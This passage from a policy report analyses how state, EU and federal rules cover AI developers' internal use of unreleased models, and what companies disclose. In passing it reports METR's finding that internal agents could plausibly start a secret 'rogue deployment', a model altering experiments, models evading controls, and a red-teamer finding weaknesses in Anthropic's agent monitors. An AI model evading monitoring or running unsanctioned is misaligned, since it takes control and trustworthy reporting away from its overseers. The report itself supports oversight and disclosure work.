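The company has to assess the model's risks as its framework requires. If it sends summaries at the end of March and June, the state receives one while researchers are using the model and another a month after they stop. If the company has chosen to report every six months, the adviser in Sacramento might not read about the model until the June summary. SB 53 doesn't list what a summary has to contain, so the summary might not identify the model.

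New York would receive much the same information. Its law covers models that operate "in whole or in part" in the state, so the researchers' use of the model there should bring it under the law. The company would need the office's agreement to report every six months, and the office could refuse because companies introduce and replace models faster than that.

In Illinois, the company would have to file a disclosure statement and send summaries in 2027, but the framework and the audit are not required until 2028. If the same four months fell in 2028, an auditor could examine the company's records of the model even after the company had stopped using it. The published audit might give outsiders their first sign that something had gone wrong, although the company could redact trade secrets.

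If some of the researchers work in the EU, the company could argue that Article 2(8) applies because they were only doing research. If it has signed the Code, it should still assess the model and report any serious incident. But the detailed report on the model would never become due. Under the White House Accord, the company's auditor and board committee might learn about the model, but the federal government's 30 days of early access would never begin.

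In all of these places, the company could obey every rule and still use the model for four months to design its successor without the public learning that the model existed.

### How well the three gaps hold up

Kwon and Casper examined these rules in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law and before New York finished amending its own. They found three gaps: rules that don't make clear whether they cover internal use, assessments that can't keep up with a changing model, and regulators who know much less than the companies. All three gaps remain, though some have narrowed.

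Coverage is most uncertain in the EU. In all three American state laws, the duties to manage internal risks and send summaries apply to any amount of internal use. Only the duty to review safeguards is limited to decisions to use a model extensively. Kwon and Casper object that nobody has defined "extensive" internal use, and Illinois copied the phrase without defining it, but this matters less than their criticism suggests because the word affects only that one duty.

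The revenue threshold may be a more serious gap. A company that sells nothing can train a model above 10^26 operations and still not be a large frontier developer, unless its affiliates have enough revenue. The companies most committed to exclusive use are therefore the most likely to escape the rules on it. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could use a powerful model internally for years without sending any of these states a summary. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but few incidents qualify, as the July breach shows.

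Kwon and Casper describe a model that passes an assessment in January and then receives new training and tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, but its developer can treat each change as too small to matter. This problem has probably become worse. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. At that pace, a three-month interval between reports contains six months of progress at the old pace.

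Illinois's yearly audits are too infrequent to keep up with a model that changes constantly, though they may discourage companies from ignoring changes that an auditor will later see. The EU Code comes closer because new tools or more computing power can trigger a new evaluation, but the developer decides whether a change has materially undermined its earlier safety case. The White House Accord calls for monitoring throughout training and deployment, which would suit such a model best if companies do it.

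Regulators have a little more information than they once did. Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator can't demand documents from a company it doesn't know it regulates. Their example is the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, which would let the government request code, training data and a model's parameters. A company with a purely internal model might never attract such a request. New York's disclosure statements and Illinois's published list of developers address this problem directly, though it was perhaps never very large for companies as well known as OpenAI and Google.

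Finding out which models a known company has and what they can do is harder. State officials receive summaries without the test results behind them and can't independently check what they receive. Illinois's auditors will be the first outsiders with a legal right to see the underlying documents, though only the ones they need to judge compliance.

Employees could also tell regulators what the summaries leave out. California and Illinois protect "covered employees" who report serious dangers, but the term refers to staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher who notices that an internal model is altering experiments may not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. In Illinois, other employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

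Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets, and that giving regulators more information could let those secrets leak to competitors. They point out that nuclear power and drug companies give regulators sensitive information long before they sell anything. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, work at nuclear plants. AI regulators would need secure offices and enough expert staff to do something similar, but in July California had one adviser.

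### No duty to report research gains

None of the three state laws requires a developer to report how much an internal model speeds up its research or how long the developer had exclusive use of a model. The public report on a released model must include the release date but not the date staff began using it, so outsiders can't calculate the release lag from it. They get neither date for a model that is never released.

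California's legislators cited competition among their reasons for SB 53, writing that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". But the duties in the law all concern catastrophic risk, safety incidents or basic facts about released models. A developer could double its lead over every rival without having to report it, as long as this endangered no one's life or property.

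The New York and Illinois laws explicitly exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from damage to property. If a developer used a secret model to take so much business from a rival that the rival's shares lost $10 billion in value, the loss would not count as a catastrophe under either law, even though it is ten times the $1 billion threshold.

The EU rules, as Kwon and Casper describe them, also concern risk. A regulator might learn that a new model has much more computing power or access to more tools, because these changes can trigger an evaluation. The regulator wouldn't learn how much money the model saved or how much sooner the next one was ready. The White House Accord is about controls on the technology and contains no request for economic information.

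State law might still indirectly require a developer to measure its research speed-up. A company has to follow the framework it publishes under a state law, so if that framework includes a threshold like Anthropic's for "dramatic acceleration", ignoring the threshold could be a violation. The state might then receive a summary of the assessment, but the summary would cover whether faster research is dangerous, not who profits from it. The company can also revise the framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

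## What developers disclose and what they could disclose

No law requires developers to report what they gain from internal models, so outsiders rely on what companies volunteer, show to evaluators and tell investors. Most of this information is about safety, but some also helps show who gains.

### System cards and risk reports

A developer normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model used only internally may never get one. The card can describe how staff used other models to build the new one, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it may leave out internal work unrelated to the release, such as ongoing research.

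Anthropic has disclosed more than this about some models. It published detailed benchmark results for Mythos Preview although it wasn't putting the model on general sale, and disclosed that it had spent 24 hours testing the model for misaligned behaviour before staff could use it widely. It also described Model 2, which it didn't plan to release.

OpenAI has published more about how its staff use models than about the unreleased models. It has released figures on agents' working hours and completed tasks, and has explained how it monitors internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Google disclosed what AlphaEvolve saved in its data centres only after using the result for more than a year.

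### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers' safety practices about twice a year. A panel of seven experts bases the grades on public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire for the Summer 2026 edition.

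Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google each got a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. The French developer Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises companies that publish their models' parameters (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Outsiders can test such models only after publication, so Mistral's objection doesn't address the time a model spends inside the company.

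The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the Winter 2025 edition also asked whether outside safety tests came before or after a company's staff got broad access to a model. One company answered "before", another "after", and a third said it had finished only the tests for certain dangers beforehand. A test that a company calls "pre-deployment" can therefore take place while its staff are already using the model.

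One of the companies had no formal risk management requirements before broad internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI replied that models at the "Critical" level of its safety framework would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. By August 2026, however, it was restricting work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities.

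Employees can correct a company's account of its internal models if they can safely report what it leaves out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five companies scored above 1. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10 for protecting staff who report that their company has deceived evaluators or suppressed safety results, while OpenAI scored 2. But only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy, and Google's score depends partly on what it told the institute privately.

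### Access for outside evaluators

A questionnaire can't show whether its answers are true. METR got closer to checking them in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says this included the models' raw reasoning, which developers usually hide from customers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies also shared non-public information about how they used the models. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without people's knowledge.

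According to Backlist, each company received a private report and had a say in which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. By contrast, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment of the company's research speed-up. Rivals would probably gain more from evidence about what makes research faster than from evidence about whether agents misbehave, so evaluators may find the first kind harder to publish.

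METR's assessment also covered only the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, so it would have missed any model that staff began using in April. Anthropic has since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which would help if they can see each new model as staff start to use it.

| Company | Disclosures about internal use | METR access in early 2026 | Summer 2026 survey | Grade for information sharing |
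|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports, share of research that Claude leads, staff's own estimates of speed-up | Yes | Answered | B+ |
| OpenAI | Agents' hours and tasks, monitoring, perplexity | Yes | Answered | B- |
| Google | Savings from AlphaEvolve | Yes | Answered | B- |
| Meta | A software-testing tool used on its apps | Yes | Answered | D+ |

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that lists its shares has to publish a prospectus for potential investors, describing its business and risks. Anthropic filed its own on 26 October 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

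Anthropic's prospectus warns that if the company uses its models to build later ones, flaws could pass from one generation to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. The passages CBS News quotes discuss internal use in general, without naming an unreleased model or putting a value on the research such models do.

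In his blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having its models improve their successors. On his reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Investors therefore know that internal use matters a great deal to Anthropic's future income, but not how much of the company's present value comes from it.

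Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that an earlier draft of the prospectus also left out how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company had said separately that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July. Anthropic devoted 31% of its draft to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 14% of its prospectus to them. But a long discussion of risks may still include no figures on how much a company uses its models internally.

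### OpenAI's perplexity figures

The perplexity scores that Jakub Pachocki published in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 are more informative. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

Before each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The geometric mean is the square root of 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

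OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all the tokens)

In the example, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would score 0. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

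The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's approximate scores, on the assumption that it uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, used in the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
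| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Models with slightly different scores can have very different abilities. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal, when OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to old mathematical questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

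The scores show how far OpenAI's next internal model leads GPT-6.2, and also when most of the improvement in pretraining came. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, and scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. An outsider who saw only benchmark results might not have known that pretraining was behind much of the recent progress.

That is also useful to a rival, which might otherwise have decided that pretraining had little more to offer. OpenAI admits that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent. The figures don't explain how OpenAI improved its models, so a rival learns where to look but still has to do the research.

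### What perplexity leaves out

The score covers only pretraining, which Mint's *Explained* lists among the limits that Pachocki acknowledges. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. GPT-5.2 had about the same score as GPT-4 but could do much more, so two internal models with the same published figures could also differ greatly in ability.

Comparing companies is harder still, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Each shorter token is easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get lower scores per token.

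Suppose one developer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.80 per token, or 800 for the whole file. Another developer divides the same file into 1,250 tokens. If its model predicts the file equally well, the total is again 800, but the score per token is 0.64. The second model would seem to have passed Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range, although it is no better than the first at predicting the file.

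Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees told Davidmanheim in reply that the adjustment was easy. But the companies would still need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's sample is its own code, which rivals could train on if OpenAI shared it. An independent evaluator could instead test each company's models on a common set of texts that it keeps secret.

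Even OpenAI's own trend is open to some doubt. The company changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and it admits that its sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blogger thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible.

Pachocki also wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no initial limit or date. He also didn't say who would verify the scores, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A limit would give companies a reason to make their scores look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim,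 thinks a developer could easily do that while losing hardly any of the abilities it cares about.

These problems matter less if the goal is only disclosure, because a company can show how fast its own models are improving even if nobody can compare its scores with another company's. Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes that other developers will follow OpenAI's example. Nathan Calvin, who has seen no private data, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's assessment already contains equivalent scores for Anthropic.

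### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues have drawn up the most detailed list of what developers should disclose about internal models. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal model use that goes to these models |
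| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many employees have access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules |

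If a company won't disclose all of this, they would have it start with four items: how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, what behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, and how much of its training process people review. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Reporting would not depend on a model's release, so it would also cover models the company never releases.

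Chan and colleagues (2026), whose work Charnock and colleagues draw on, look more closely at the automation of AI research. They want to know how compute and staff move towards internal use, since this can show how quickly a company is automating its research. They also want to know how much freedom models have, how closely people supervise them, and how often they misbehave, for example by evading controls.

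Charnock and colleagues also credit Stix and colleagues with recommending regular reports on internal models, together with outside evaluations or oversight bodies. Stix and colleagues worry about a few people secretly controlling a very powerful model, so they care more about who has access than about how fast research goes.

All three proposals aim mainly at safety, which affects what they include. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority than what the model does, how much autonomy it has and how the company monitors it. That ranking makes sense if the main concern is an accident. But the length of use is one of the most useful facts a developer could publish for estimating how the gains are divided, because outsiders can't calculate the release lag without it.

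Their compute figure is similarly limited. It measures what share of the company's own model use goes to internally deployed models, but not how the company divides all its compute between research and customers. A company could keep that share constant while moving thousands of chips from customers to research.

### What disclosure costs

Disclosure can reveal a developer's plans as well as how it uses its models. A rival that learns of a new training run can prepare for the product months in advance. Disclosure may also make companies race. If a developer reveals that it has moved much of its compute to internal research, competitors may feel they have to do the same.

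Information about safeguards can help attackers, including models that might try to get around their own monitoring, but it can also help defenders. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could then fix the weaknesses without making the details public.

Companies may also avoid studying their own practices too closely if they have to publish whatever they find.

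Delaying disclosure reduces the commercial harm to developers. Suppose a developer reports in December that its staff began using a new model in March. Open-weight developers were about four months behind the best public models in early 2026, so by December many rivals might have something similar. They would gain little from learning the date, but it would be just as useful to an economist as it was in March. A nine-month-old report on a dangerous model, however, may be useless to a safety regulator. Developers should therefore report dangers to regulators immediately, but they can wait to publish information about who gains from internal deployment.

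Aggregation means publishing totals or averages instead of details. OpenAI did something like this in August when it published the percentage changes in the compute it allocated to different models, but not the number of chips. A developer could likewise publish a quarterly average, which would hide a sudden change in strategy. An average across companies hides much less when it covers only a few. If an evaluator published the average for two developers, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own figure.

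In confidential reporting, a company gives the details to a regulator or evaluator, who publishes only conclusions. Charnock and colleagues favour this for the most sensitive information, together with a short public summary. It protects secrets better than delayed publication because the public never sees the details, but the public has to trust the regulator or evaluator. An evaluator can make its conclusions easier to trust by publishing a range for each estimate and explaining how much the estimate depends on confidential evidence.

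None of these methods ensures that the figures are true. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That may be too optimistic about listed companies, whose share prices could depend on how fast investors think their research is going. An outside evaluator should therefore check at least the speed-up and compute figures.

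### A specimen disclosure

A disclosure about how the gains are divided could be much shorter than one about safety. The example below is for an imaginary model and would appear in September 2027, two months after the model's release.

| Item | Specimen entry | Public today? |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 1 March 2027 | Rarely. For Mythos Preview, outsiders know only that it was available inside for at least six weeks before its announcement |
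| Share of all compute used internally | 45% from March to mid-July, up from 35% in the previous quarter | Not in this form. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for parts of their research compute |
| Measured speed-up over working without AI | 1.7 with this model (range 1.5 to 2.0); 1.4 with the best public model. An outside evaluator made both estimates | Partly for Anthropic, through METR and its own reports. OpenAI publishes usage and output instead |
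| Release date | 15 July 2027 | Yes, for released models |
| Results published | A way of selecting training data, found on 1 April and published on 1 September. Two other methods remain confidential | Partly. Companies announce many results, but seldom how many they keep |

The first and fourth entries show that the developer had exclusive use of the model for four and a half months. Its research went 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI, compared with 1.4 times for outsiders using the best public model. The head start was therefore 0.3 × 4.5, or about 1.4 months of progress at the pace of research without AI. The evaluator's range gives a head start of between two weeks and 2.7 months. The head start over a rival with its own strong internal model would have been smaller.

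The compute entry shows that customers' share of the company's compute fell from 65% to 55%, which a list of products would miss. Customers had about 15% less compute if the company's total stayed the same, but slightly more than before if the total grew by a fifth. The company could also disclose the percentage growth in its total compute without revealing how many chips it has.

The last entry helps outsiders estimate the retained share. If the data-selection method stays useful for a year, the developer had it exclusively for at most five of those twelve months. If, as in the simple model of the retained share, the developer keeps all the value while it alone has the method and a tenth once others have it, it keeps at most 47.5% of the total. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for the two confidential methods, but they know that their overall estimate omits them.

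A model that never reaches the market has no release date, so its developer could avoid disclosure if the report were due only after release. A deadline counted from first internal use, such as nine months after it, would cover these models too. The date of first internal use is probably also the easiest item for companies to add now, because they already know it and publishing it would reveal nothing about how they built the model. Outsiders could use it to replace most of today's minimum estimates of release lags with actual figures.
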